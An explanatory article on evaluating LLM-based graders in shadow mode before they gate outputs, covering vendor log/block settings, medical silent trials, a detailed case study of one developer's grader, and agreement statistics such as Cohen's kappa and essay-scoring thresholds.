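# Running AI graders in shadow mode before they can block outputs

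## Graders, gates and shadow mode

A grader is an automated system that scores an output or gives it a pass or fail verdict. Companies with products built on large language models use graders because the products generate far more text than staff can read. A gate is a point at which a grader's verdict decides whether an output, a change or a release goes forward. Before an organisation puts a grader at a gate, it can run the grader in shadow mode, in which the grader scores real work and the organisation records the verdicts without acting on them.

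Suppose a retailer has a support assistant that answers customers' questions about orders and refunds using the company's help pages. Most of its answers are right, but it occasionally tells a customer she has sixty days to return a coat when the policy allows thirty. The retailer has built a grader to stop such answers, but doesn't know how many it would miss or how many good answers it would hold back. So for some weeks the grader scores every answer, but all of them still go out as before. Staff who know the refund policy independently judge a share of the same answers. The retailer then compares the two sets of verdicts and decides whether to promote the grader, which means moving it from shadow mode to a role in which its verdicts have consequences.

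### Rules, tests and judges

The simplest graders are fixed rules, such as a few lines of code that check whether an answer contains a link or stays under a length limit. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026), a technical report on evaluating LLM applications, breaks the vague demands on a support chatbot into more specific checks. "Helpful" becomes a response within five seconds, with steps the customer can act on and no jargon. "Accurate" becomes claims that the retrieved documents support, dates and numbers that match the source, and a refusal when the sources are insufficient. A program can time the response, but no fixed rule can determine whether the steps are useful to the customer.

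A test pairs an input with an expected outcome written in advance. Chrome for Developers' guide *Run evaluations* describes one for an app that designs website themes. If a company is called "Gym" and its whole description is "Gym.", the app should stop with an error for too little context, not invent a business. Tests like this are exact, but nobody has written expected outcomes for the new questions customers will ask.

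An LLM judge can grade that answer too. It is a grader built on a language model, which receives the output with a rubric (a list of written criteria) and returns a score or verdict. Commey roughly estimates the cost at $10 to $50 per thousand outputs, compared with $1,000 or more for human evaluation. The judge can also make mistakes that a fixed rule can't. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a grader for a running LLM system. Five fixed rules check for signs of past failures, such as an error code inside text meant for a reader, and only outputs that trip a rule go to an LLM judge. Within its first week, the judge wrongly reported that the system had cut a text short, because the grader had shortened the text before showing it to the judge. Wu's program now searches the output for every piece of evidence the judge quotes and discards anything it can't find word for word.

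### Four roles

The same grader code can be used in four ways. In offline scoring, the retailer runs the grader on stored answers, such as those a new version of the assistant gives to two hundred old questions. In shadow scoring, the retailer runs it on live answers and logs the verdicts. In advisory use, a person sees the verdict and decides what to do. For example, a support agent sees a warning beside a draft and then sends the draft or rewrites it. In gating, a fail verdict blocks the answer without needing a person to review it.

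Real systems don't always fit neatly into one of these categories. Wu's grader can be set to shadow, the default, or on. In shadow, its verdicts appear in a labelled part of a daily report and don't affect scores or alerts. When the grader is on, its verdicts feed the system's quality scores and can page a human. Even then it blocks nothing, so under the scheme above Wu promoted it to adviser. This still counts as a promotion because a false alarm now wastes someone's time and distorts a score.

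Gates can also be placed at different points. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026), on serving language models for anti-fraud and anti-money-laundering work, puts an LLM judge at the release gate. The judge scores a candidate system's outputs before rollout, away from live requests, and its scores help decide whether the candidate ships. Human investigators and the final compliance review stay in place. For the retailer, a release gate would hold back a new version of the assistant, while an answer gate holds back one reply to one customer. A wrong verdict does more damage at the release gate, but people have time to question it there, unlike at the answer gate, where the customer is waiting.

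It also helps to separate the grader from the gate in the software. The tool described in Amazon Web Services' *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* returns a score between 0 and 1 for each safety check and takes no action. Developers decide how their application uses the score. Arize, which sells monitoring tools, divides the work the same way in its example of a customer-support assistant. Its product records the result of each check, and the application does any blocking.

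### Four outcomes, and a treacherous term

Interpreting a grader's verdict in a shadow run requires comparing it with the reference label, an expert's verdict on the same output. The grader and the expert can each give one of two verdicts, so the comparison table has four cells.

| | Expert passes the answer | Expert fails the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes the answer** | True pass | False pass |
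| **Grader fails the answer** | False fail | True fail |

The grader makes a false pass if it passes the sixty-day answer, and a false fail if it fails a correct answer because the wording differs from the help page. Neither error changes what the customer gets in shadow mode. At a gate, a false fail does new harm because it blocks a good answer the customer would otherwise have received. A false pass lets through an answer that would have gone out anyway, so it makes matters worse only if the retailer has cut back its other checks because it trusts the grader. The agreement rate is the share of all outputs on which the grader and the expert give the same verdict, whether pass or fail. The false-pass rate is the share of expert-failed answers that the grader passed.

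Many papers and products use the term "false positive" instead, which has opposite meanings depending on which verdict counts as positive. Security engineers count a flag as positive, so in AWS's *How are the metrics and logs formatted for the count rule action*, a help page for a web firewall, a false positive is legitimate traffic that a rule blocks. Wu uses the term the same way. But a team that thinks of its grader as an exam, with a pass as the positive result, will use it for a bad answer that got through.

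Confusing the two meanings of "false positive" can reverse how a reader understands a result. Wu reports that the fixed rules had zero false positives in four offline cases, meaning that they raised no false alarms. The same rules missed all four new kinds of failure that Wu held out for testing, so a reader who took "zero false positives" to mean that no bad output got through would be wrong.

### Practices that look similar

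An offline test set is a fixed collection of inputs. Commey recommends 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run on every change. Chrome for Developers adds a set of about 1,000 and warns that a team that adjusts its prompt every day to pass the same tests will overfit to them. A shadow run uses whatever customers ask. These inputs have no answer key, so experts have to supply the labels afterwards.

In a canary release, a team applies a change to a small part of the real traffic and watches for problems. The change affects the users in that part. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version that serves 5% of users fails on 20% of their requests, so 1% of all requests fail. The retailer would be running a canary if it let its grader block answers for one customer in twenty. This might be a sensible step after shadow mode, but the grader would block good answers for some of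 those customers.

AWS's *Validation of models in production* describes A/B testing for competing models, where two versions run side by side and each request goes to only one. The retailer could gate the answers it sends to half its customers and see whether that half complains less. A shadow run can't measure the effect on complaints because the grader doesn't change the answers customers receive.

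When people review every output, a person makes each decision. Human review can continue while a grader runs in shadow mode, and it should continue where a bad answer could do real damage. A shadow grader can't block outputs, so even if it fails the sixty-day answer, the customer still receives it.

Most guides to "shadow testing" describe shadowing a new model rather than a grader. AWS's *Shadow tests* is typical. The platform copies live requests to the new version but returns only the old version's responses to users. The team can log the new responses and compare the two versions on the suggested measures, latency and error rate. Shadowing a grader instead produces one answer, which the customer sees, and a hidden verdict on it. The team has nothing to compare that verdict with unless an expert also judges the answer. A grader can be fast and never crash but still be wrong about refunds,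 so latency and error rate don't settle the main question, which is whether its verdicts are correct.

### Where shadow mode comes from

Engineers and clinicians were testing new systems without letting the outputs take effect before LLM judges existed. In software the practice is called traffic mirroring, "also called shadowing" in the documentation of Istio, an open-source system that directs traffic between the parts of a large application. A copy of the live traffic goes to a second version of a service, and the system ignores that version's responses. Google calls this teeing and warns that the copied traffic can disturb the system it is only supposed to observe. If the two versions share a cache (a store of recent results), each request leaves a result there that its duplicate can reuse, which makes the speed measurements worthless.

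Monitor-only modes in security tools are closer to a shadow grader, because they record a verdict without acting on it. In AWS's web firewall, a rule set to Count records each request it matches but doesn't block it. AWS advises customers to start with every rule on Count and to do so on production traffic, because only real users supply enough volume and variety to test the rules fairly. A blocking rule ends the inspection of a request and a counting rule doesn't, so in Count mode later rules also match requests that they would never have reached, which inflates their counts. Similarly, if the retailer shadowed several graders in a row, adding up their fail verdicts would overstate the number of answers that the finished gate would stop.

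Medicine has the most developed version of shadow mode, the silent trial. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) defines it as running an AI system within a hospital's working systems without affecting patient care, and lists "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" among its other names. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports one that exposed a failure in a model. The model predicted from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. From August to December 2020, a research team recorded its predictions on new patients, while clinicians treated those patients as usual without seeing the predictions. On the original data, the model had an AUC of 0.90, a measure of how well it ranks obstructed kidneys above the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the new patients, its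 AUC was 0.50, and at the chosen cut-off it classified every kidney as obstructed.

The main cause was the image format. The original images were processed JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs too, the score rose to about 0.85. No clinician had acted on the bad predictions.

Even in medicine, there is no settled method for shadow-mode evaluations, which are sometimes called silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025, with widely differing terms and purposes, and no formal guidelines for health settings. Most papers reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the system's outputs against what clinicians on site found to be true. A shadow grader has the same gap if nobody compares its verdicts with an expert's.

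### Log and block

In current products, shadow mode can be a single setting. LiteLLM is software that sits between an application and the language models it calls, where it can inspect the traffic. LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a grader that scores each response from 0 to 100 on criteria the developer writes. The overall score is a weighted average across the criteria, with weights that add up to 100. The developer also sets a threshold, 80 by default, and sets `on_failure` to either log or block.

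| What happens in grading | `on_failure: log` | `on_failure: block` |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 80 or more | Customer gets the answer | Customer gets the answer |
| Score below 80 | Customer gets the answer; the log keeps the verdict | The request fails with an error, verdicts attached |
| Judge call fails, or its verdict is unreadable | Customer gets the answer; the log keeps a warning | Customer gets the answer; the log keeps a warning |

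The two modes differ only in the middle row, which is the gate. The bottom row shows that the grader "fails open", meaning that answers go out ungraded when the judge breaks down, even in block mode. A retailer that counts only the judge's false passes will therefore undercount the bad answers that reach customers.

The weights are worth checking before anyone changes log to block. LiteLLM's sample configuration gives 60 points to helpfulness (including correctness) and 40 to tone. An answer with a perfect tone score therefore needs only 67 for helpfulness to pass, since 0.6 × 67 + 0.4 × 100 = 80.2. A warm, well-phrased answer that gives the wrong refund period might well pass. Chrome for Developers handles this kind of trade-off with a veto in its sample scorecard, where any finding of toxicity sets the whole score to zero. The retailer could treat policy errors the same way.

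Other vendors offer the same choice under other names. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) introduced a detect mode, which previews what a set of safeguards would do before a customer deploys them. Google Cloud's *Model Armor v1 API* has "inspect only" and "inspect and block" modes. LiteLLM and Google Cloud both block by default, which is less safe than Wu's default because a team that never changes the setting has a gate from the first request and no shadow run.

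Log mode can also affect the live product. Each graded response requires an extra model call. According to LiteLLM, if the judge keeps failing, the gateway can temporarily stop using a model connection that the judge shares with customer traffic. A separate connection for the judge would avoid that.

Switching a grader from logging to blocking is risky partly because it is so easy. Galileo's *Production Guardrails for AI* attributes production incidents to teams that start blocking with the same judge and threshold they used for logging. Galileo sells guardrails and so has an interest in making this point, but the arithmetic supports it. If a judge wrongly fails one in twenty good answers, the errors are only a nuisance in a log, but once the judge can block, one in twenty customers who would have received a good answer don't get it. Wu goes further, criticizing existing frameworks for guarding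 LLM systems because they let a team specify what a guard enforces but provide no method for deciding in advance when it should be allowed to enforce it, so that the team's hope for success doesn't sway the decision.

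## How a shadow run works and what it can show

The retailer starts its shadow run by freezing the grader. It records the exact version of the language model behind the judge, the prompt, the rubric, the pass mark and the code that prepares each answer for grading, and changes none of them until the run ends. If someone rewords the rubric in the third week, the verdicts from the first two weeks will have come from a different grader. The model is the hardest part to keep fixed, because the retailer probably rents it from a provider that updates it. Commey recommends checking a judge against human labels again after every such update, and deciding in advance how much agreement is enough.

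The application then sends the grader a copy of each live answer. Stored answers may be a poor guide to what customers will ask next month, although they would be easier to handle. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* similarly argues for using live data in hospitals because they reflect the real mix of cases, the variation in how scans come out and the working routine, all of which older training data may miss. The copy has to include everything the grader needs. For a refund answer, that means the customer's question, the help pages the assistant consulted and the reply.

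The log records each verdict with its reasons, the time, and the grader's version and mode. Some products produce part of this record automatically. For example, AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode that returns its findings in a trace, a record of how the software processed the request. A retailer that builds its own log needs to record separately when the grader doesn't answer, or it will look as if every answer was perfect on a day when the grader was down.

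Who may read the log during the run depends on what the run is for. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports a shadow run in which radiologists and clinicians couldn't see the AI's output, which the team reviewed afterwards. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that controls a company's use of language models. In its shadow mode, users and administrators can see how much of a new limit they have used, but the gateway blocks nothing. That works for a usage limit because nobody has to judge whether the count is right. The retailer should hide its grader's verdicts during the run, because a support agent who sees a fail may correct the answer, and the run would then affect the work.

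Experts can't label every answer, so the retailer draws a sample, which has to include answers that the grader passed. If the experts see only the fails, the retailer learns how many of them were false alarms but nothing about the sixty-day answers that the grader passed. A random sample of all the answers, with extra fails added if fails are rare, covers both. The experts label the answers before they see the grader's verdicts. In *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML*, reviewers of sampled cases may record the output they expected, a written account or rubric scores as well as a label. Such notes later help explain why an expert and the grader disagreed.

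Some disagreements have causes other than grader error. The expert may have misread the policy, the rubric may be vague, or the copy may have left out the help page that made the answer correct. Kwong and colleagues found that the distributions of infants' ages and of the side of the obstructed kidney, as well as the image format, had changed between their original data and the silent trial of their kidney model. After the team dealt with these problems, the model scored an AUC of 0.85 to 0.91 across two independent silent-trial datasets. Independent data matters because a team that corrects a grader on one batch of answers can expect it to do well on that batch.

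At the end of the run, the retailer decides whether to promote the grader, run it longer, repair it or drop it. The chest X-ray team used its shadow results to choose the system's settings and prepare a formal safety case. Before the run, the retailer should write down which results would lead to which decision.

### Wu's assistant

Few teams have published a grader's shadow run from start to finish. Wu did so in October 2026, including the parts that went badly. Wu owns and operates the system, a personal assistant that runs on one Mac. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped build it. The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs, many of which read sources and write digests or analyses that it sends Wu over messaging apps.

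An earlier study, *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), motivated the grader. It examined 22 incidents in which something had broken and no alarm had reached a person. The system had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic checks on pieces of code), which kept passing through most of the incidents. People found about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing something wrong. In the strangest incidents, the assistant had turned an internal error into fluent prose. Once, a logging bug stored an error page in place of source material, and the language model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" and built the grader to catch it.

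The grader runs once a day, at 06:30, and has two layers. The first consists of the five fixed rules, which look for:

- error codes or retry messages inside text meant for the reader;
- phrases such as "research shows" attached to a blog or a social media post;
- exact wording from earlier fabrications;
- claims that one thing "is essentially" another, with no tag rating the evidence;
- filler repeated three or more times, or headings with nothing under them.

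The second layer, the LLM judge, checks whether the sources support the claims, whether the text answers a question nobody asked, whether it presents stray system output as news, and whether it is formatted like a report but has no content. The judge reads only text that the rules have flagged, so it isn't called on days when no rule fires, and it can't catch bad text that the rules miss.

Before the shadow run, Wu tested whether each rule had an effect by switching it off and confirming that an old failure then got through. All six test cases behaved as expected. The precaution was sensible because 67 checks on this system had once executed empty strings for months. Wu also reviewed 24 past incidents to see how many a grader of this type could have caught. Three were clearly within its scope and five were partly within it. The other 16 had left no trace in any text the owner would read,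 for example because a process had died silently or someone had skipped a deployment step.

### One false alarm, then nothing

The first production run, on 29 June 2026, raised a false alarm. About ten of the assistant's sources share a star-rating field, whose values naturally repeat, and the rule against repeated filler flagged them as padding. In live mode, the same alarm would have recurred every day, lowering quality scores and obscuring real problems. Wu fixed the rule that day to distinguish repeated ratings from repeated sentences, then re-ran the offline tests. The official 26-day shadow window opened the next morning, so it covers only the repaired grader, which issued no verdicts during that time.

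Wu had set three criteria for promotion before reading the shadow data, and all three had to hold:

1. No systematic false alarm, meaning one that recurs daily or across several sources, remains unfixed.
2. The grader has made at least one confirmed catch, or the window is clean.
3. The cost is sustainable, with close to zero judge calls on clean days.

The idea comes from preregistration in experimental science, where researchers commit to an analysis before they see the results so they can't pick the one that favors them. Wu saw that builders want to ship what they have built, but that fear of noisy alerts can also keep a useful check in shadow mode permanently. This system had a history of both.

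On 24 July, Wu pulled the data and checked the criteria. The false alarm had been fixed, the window was clean, and the clean days had required no judge calls, so the decision was to promote.

The second criterion let the grader through without a single confirmed catch. A broken grader that passed everything would also have met all three criteria, because it would have raised no false alarms, had a clean window and cost nothing. The evidence that Wu's grader could catch anything came entirely from the offline tests, in which it recognised six old failures and missed four new ones. Wu defends the criterion on the ground that a silent grader adds no noise when it goes live, and that waiting indefinitely for a catch is a bias of its own. The decision can also be reversed by changing one setting. This is a fair argument for a grader that only adjusts scores and sends alerts.

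The case for the LLM judge is weaker still. No rule fired during the shadow window or the live window that followed, and the manual override that would have called the judge anyway is off by default. So by Wu's account, the judge never ran in either window, and Wu promoted both layers of the grader after a shadow run that had tested only one. The low cost that met the third criterion also suggests that the judge didn't run.

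| Dates in 2026 | Mode | Days counted | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 June | First runs, before the official window | None | A false alarm, fixed the same day |
| 30 June to 25 July | Shadow | 26 | 0 |
| 26 July | Live, but the log didn't yet record the mode | Excluded | 0 |
| 27 July to 7 August | Live | 12 | 0 |
| 8 August | Live, but the computer was off | No data | None |

Wu had hoped to report the grader's live precision, which is the share of its fail verdicts that turn out to be right. But the grader issued no fail verdicts, so the share was zero divided by zero. Wu had decided in advance to treat such a window as an absence of evidence, not as 100% precision, and therefore reports live precision as undefined. Wu claims only that the promotion was safe, in the sense that it brought no flood of alerts, no disturbance to the scores and no extra model costs.

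The paper is inconsistent about when Wu froze the analysis rules. According to the abstract, this happened before the live window opened. According to the body, it happened on 31 July, five days after the first live day but before anyone had read the window's data. Even that weaker claim needs qualifying, because an audit had already examined the live mode on its first day. The delay can't have changed the result much, since there were no verdicts to classify. It might have in a busier window, because the rules determine which days count and what counts as a false alarm.

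### A switch connected to nothing

A single setting was meant to switch the grader from shadow to live mode. Before using it, Wu checked the mechanism and found that the program that launches the grader never loaded the file containing the setting. The grader had been running in shadow mode only because that was the default in the code. If Wu had changed the setting to live without checking, the grader would have stayed in shadow mode and nobody would have been told.

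The same check revealed that the system's automatic tests had been running on the production computer and writing invented failures into the grader's real score history, about three times a day for roughly two months. Wu stopped the tests from writing there and added a rule to exclude any such rows from the analysis, but the rule matched no rows when the analysis ran.

Even with the switch connected, live mode at first changed nothing, because the program added the grader's verdicts to the list of problems after it had built the prompt used to calculate the quality score. The daily report was wrongly labeled as including the verdicts in scoring. An audit on the first live day found this error and another: when the judge cleared a text that a rule had flagged, the program attached the judge's confidence to the wrong verdict, so 90% confidence that a text was fine would have appeared as 90%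 confidence that it was bad.

Faults like these are hard to notice when the grader issues no verdicts, because a live grader and a shadow grader then leave the scores the same. Wu could have watched all 12 live days without learning that the switch did nothing. Someone had to read the code, or force a fail verdict through the system and see whether the score changed. The company gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* deals with part of the problem by reporting both the policy an administrator has saved and the policy the gateway is enforcing. That would have exposed Wu's unread settings file, but probably not the scoring fault, where the software was in live mode and the verdicts arrived too late to affect the scores.

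Wu lists ten such faults in the grader up to the end of the study. People found nearly all of them by auditing the code or reading the grader's reports skeptically. The grader's own daily critique contained a partial hint about one, a mention of a stale warning that Wu followed up.

### How far the study carries

The paper covers one system with one human operator. Wu and Claude built the grader, labelled the past incidents and would have judged whether each live verdict was right. Claude also drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. No independent person labelled anything, so we don't know how often a second expert would have agreed. Wu discloses all of this and has published the incident reports, the grader and the test cases. Outsiders can re-run the offline tests, but that wouldn't give them an independent opinion on whether the labels were right.

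The study also didn't include the sampling step, in which an expert reviews a random set of the texts that the grader passed. Instead, Wu's rule was to count a miss if a human found a failure of the relevant kind before the grader did. No misses turned up in the 12 live days, but that result depends on what the owner happened to read and notice, and 12 days is short for failures that had sometimes taken weeks to surface.

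The grader may also have had less to find. Wu learned which rules to write from incidents that had also led to repairs elsewhere in the assistant, and those repairs probably made fail-plausible texts rarer by the time the grader went live. Wu acknowledges that the live data can't show whether the grader had nothing to catch or was unable to catch anything.

Finally, live mode affected only scores and alerts, and the grader couldn't have blocked a text anyway because it read each day's output at 06:30 the next morning. Wu's relaxed second criterion suits a grader with such limited effects. It would be much harder to defend for a retailer that planned to let its grader block refund answers and then to cut the number of staff who check them.

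### Reading a quiet window

A low flag rate on ordinary traffic suggests that a grader would rarely interrupt users. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its newer safety classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The earlier system raised refusals by 0.38% on the 5,000 sampled conversations in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). If nearly all the flagged queries were harmless, the newer system would wrongly interrupt about one user request in two thousand. The flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed, since a classifier that flagged nothing would have an even lower rate.

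Drug researchers have long faced the same problem when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that a side effect nobody saw in a trial may still exist. If the search was thorough and the sample was larger than 30, a rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the side effect's rate at three divided by the number of patients, with 95% confidence.

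Wu's two windows add up to 38 days without a false alarm, so the rule gives three divided by 38, or about 0.08. If those days were typical and independent of one another, false alarms should occur on no more than about 8% of days, which is useful to know before letting a grader page someone. The rule can't give a limit for missed failures, because that would mean dividing by the number of bad texts the grader read, and the study identified none in either window.

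Expert labels would have helped, but they can't show that a grader catches bad answers if it never issued a fail verdict. Suppose the retailer's grader passes every answer for a month, and experts then label 300 of them. If they find 12 bad answers, the grader passed all 12, so its false-pass rate in the sample is 100%. If they find none, the rate is undefined, and the retailer learns that its assistant is doing well but not whether the grader would catch bad answers.

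A lack of verdicts can be misleading, as it was after Wu's study ended. The grader stayed live and by 5 October had logged another 56 daily records, again without a verdict. On 18 August, Wu read a routine nightly digest and found that the assistant had invented a credibility label for one source and rated a social media post higher than it deserved. Both were fail-plausible errors in the sort of text the grader was meant to check, but none of its five rules could detect them. Wu wrote a sixth rule the same day. Later that month, Wu noticed that a digest took nearly all its citations from a single calendar month, which the grader had also failed to flag.

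On 28 September, an audit found that the grader hadn't read everything it reported on. For any source that ran more than once a day, it had kept only the last section. The fault predated the shadow window, so some of the text from those 38 quiet days had never reached the rules. Comparing the number of sections the assistant produced with the number the grader read would have revealed the fault in the first week.

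During the shadow run, the retailer can add known bad answers, including the one about sixty days, to the grader's copy of the traffic, where no customer will see them. If the log shows a fail for each, the answers reached the grader, the judge ran and the verdicts were recorded properly. A month with no fails in the log would not establish any of this. Planted answers test only for mistakes that someone has already thought of, so the experts have to keep reading answers that the grader has passed to find new kinds of mistake.

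## How closely a grader agrees with experts

At the end of its shadow run, the retailer has two verdicts on each sampled answer, one from the grader and one from an expert. The simplest comparison is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = (answers both pass + answers both fail) / all answers

A grader can agree with experts most of the time and still be useless. Suppose experts label 1,000 answers and find 900 good and 100 bad. A grader that passes everything matches the experts on the 900 good answers, so its agreement rate is 90%, but it would block none of the bad ones. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* warns about this kind of grader, which it calls a "lazy judge".

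Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

kappa = (agreement rate − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the grader and the expert would match if each assigned verdicts at random while keeping its own overall shares of passes and fails. It equals the product of the two pass shares plus the product of the two fail shares. For the grader that passes everything, this is 1.0 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Its agreement rate is also 0.9, so its kappa is 0, whereas perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

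A more selective grader might fail 60 of the 100 bad answers and, by mistake, 60 of the 900 good ones. It would also agree with the experts 90% of the time, but its chance agreement would be only 0.804, so its kappa would be (0.9 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or 0.49.

| Grader and sample | Bad answers it fails | Good answers it fails | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything, 10% of answers bad | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 90% | 0 |
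| Selective, 10% bad | 60 of 100 | 60 of 900 | 90% | 0.49 |
| Selective, 1% bad | 6 of 10 | 66 of 990 | 93% | 0.13 |
| Selective, 50% bad | 300 of 500 | 33 of 500 | 77% | 0.53 |

The selective grader behaves the same way in all three of its rows, but its kappa ranges from 0.13 to 0.53 because the mix of answers changes. If a retailer adds extra fails to its sample because fails are rare, kappa will therefore be higher than on live traffic unless the retailer weights the answers back to their real proportions. Kappa also treats false passes and false fails as equally bad, so a grader used as a gate should be judged on its false-pass rate as well.

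Many graders give scores instead of verdicts, and for those the size of a miss matters. Quadratic weighted kappa squares the gap between the two scores, so a miss by two points counts four times as much as a miss by one:

weighted kappa = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here O is the share of answers that the expert scored i and the grader scored j, and E is the share expected by chance. Suppose experts rate the tone of 100 answers from 0 to 2 and give 40 answers a 0, 20 a 1 and 40 a 2. Two graders each give the same number of 0s, 1s and 2s as the experts and match them on 80 answers, so both have an ordinary kappa of 0.69. The weighted kappa is 0.88 for a grader whose misses are all by one point and 0.50 for one whose misses are all by two. When the only verdicts are pass and fail, weighted and ordinary kappa are identical.

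### Experts as the yardstick

A grader that matches an expert 80% of the time might be poor or excellent, depending on how often a second expert would match the first. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a paper on when LLM judges can stand in for people, points out that individual humans also disagree with the majority verdict, so even a person wouldn't get a perfect score. The best achievable score varies by task. Usually, at least two experts label the same outputs, and the grader's agreement with them is compared with their agreement with each other.

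The Chrome for Developers guide calls for a kappa of at least 0.61 between the experts before anyone tests the judge against them. If agreement is lower, the team should read the cases on which the experts disagreed and rewrite the rubric. One designer may take "playful" to mean creative language while another takes it to mean bright colors, and a judge using that rubric will be just as inconsistent. The 0.61 threshold is a convention, and the guide treats a kappa above 0.81 as a reason to check whether the task is too easy.

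A machine's scores can correlate more closely with a human rater's than two human raters' scores do with each other. The guide also claims that a judge can't be more aligned than the humans who built it, which is good advice about rubrics but not strictly true of the statistics. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023), from the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS), examined a question on an English test that asked school pupils to describe a picture. Human raters and a machine scored the descriptions from 0 to 2. The scores of two human raters had a correlation of 0.82. The machine's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the pupils' "true scores", the average that many raters would give. Statisticians estimate the correlation with true scores by dividing the machine's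 correlation with one rater by the square root of the correlation between two raters, so the machine's correlation with a single rater must have been about 0.90.

The machine agreed with a human more closely than two humans agreed with each other. This can happen because both people's errors reduce their agreement, while a machine that makes few errors disagrees with a person mostly because of the person's errors. Agreement between experts is therefore a benchmark that a good grader can exceed.

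Agreement between experts becomes a poor benchmark when the experts often disagree. The team can fix the rubric if that is the cause, but some disagreements are matters of taste. A grader can then agree with the experts about as often as they agree with each other and still not be much use, because their verdicts have little in common. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a grader giving random labels never passed their test when agreement between humans, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was above 0.1, but began to pass below that level. Alpha is related to kappa and can handle any number of raters. They advise against using the test when alpha is under 0.2. The retailer can expect its experts to agree on refund periods, which the policy states, and less often on tone, so it should report agreement on each separately.

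### The essay-scoring thresholds

Educational testing has explicit thresholds for how closely automated scores should agree with human ones, and they are worth borrowing because there is no comparable public standard for graders in AI products. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) sets out guidelines for high-stakes tests in which automated scoring complements human scoring. Testing programmes have widely adopted three numerical conditions from it, which are given by Casabianca and colleagues.

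| Condition | Threshold | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa, or correlation, between grader and human | At least 0.70 | Scores with too much noise or too many wide misses |
| Human–human weighted kappa minus grader–human weighted kappa | Less than 0.10 | A grader clearly worse than a second human |
| Standardized difference in mean scores | Less than 0.15 | A grader that is generous or harsh overall |

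The argument for a threshold of 0.70 is that its square is about one half, so the scoring model accounts for roughly half the variation in scores and error accounts for the rest. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and nobody has shown that harm begins just below it.

The second condition matters most when a task is easy for people. If two humans reach an agreement of 0.85 and the grader reaches 0.72 with a human, the grader is above the floor but fails because its agreement is 0.13 lower than theirs. The floor matters most when people find the task hard and two humans reach only 0.65. A grader that equals them still fails, so a team can't promote a mediocre grader just because its experts are inconsistent.

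The third condition uses the mean grader score minus the mean human score, divided by the standard deviation of the human scores. A small difference in means barely lowers weighted kappa. Suppose the grader's and the experts' scores have the same mean, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.75. If the grader then adds 0.2 to every score, weighted kappa falls only from 0.75 to 0.74, but the difference in means is 0.2 and the grader fails the condition. At a gate with a fixed pass mark, the added 0.2 would let through every answer that had been just below the mark.

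A grader can meet these conditions and still predict pupils' true scores poorly. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question on which a scoring model had a weighted kappa of 0.86 and a standardized difference of 0.01, which would normally be good enough to approve it for use. But they calculated that the model's scores reduced the squared error in predicting true scores by only 25%, compared with giving every pupil the average. A perfect scorer would remove all the error. The calculation needs a sample of answers that more than one person has scored, and it has no accepted pass mark yet.

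Williamson and colleagues considered agreement insufficient on its own, so they also asked whether the scoring suited the test's purpose, whether the scores were related to independent measures and held up across tasks and test forms, and how the scores affected subgroups of test takers.

### The alternative annotator test

A grader might also meet a threshold because of a lucky sample. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) replaces the fixed threshold with a statistical test of whether a grader could take the place of a human annotator. The retailer would run the test as follows.

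1. At least three experts label the same answers, usually 50 to 100 of them, and the grader labels them too.
2. The retailer sets one expert aside, say Ana. For each answer, it compares how well the grader matches the remaining experts with how well Ana matches them.
3. It calculates the share of answers on which the grader does at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana does at least as well as the grader. Ties count toward both.
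4. It tests whether the grader's share is significantly higher than Ana's share minus a margin. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. It repeats this for each expert, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 answers the grader and Ana tie on 80, the grader does better on 8 and Ana does better on 12. The grader then does at least as well as Ana on a share of 0.88 of the answers, and Ana does at least as well as the grader on 0.92. With a margin of 0.2, the grader's share has to beat 0.92 minus 0.2, or 0.72. It does so comfortably, so the grader wins against Ana even though she matched her colleagues more often. With a margin of 0.1, the same 100 answers wouldn't be enough for a significant result.

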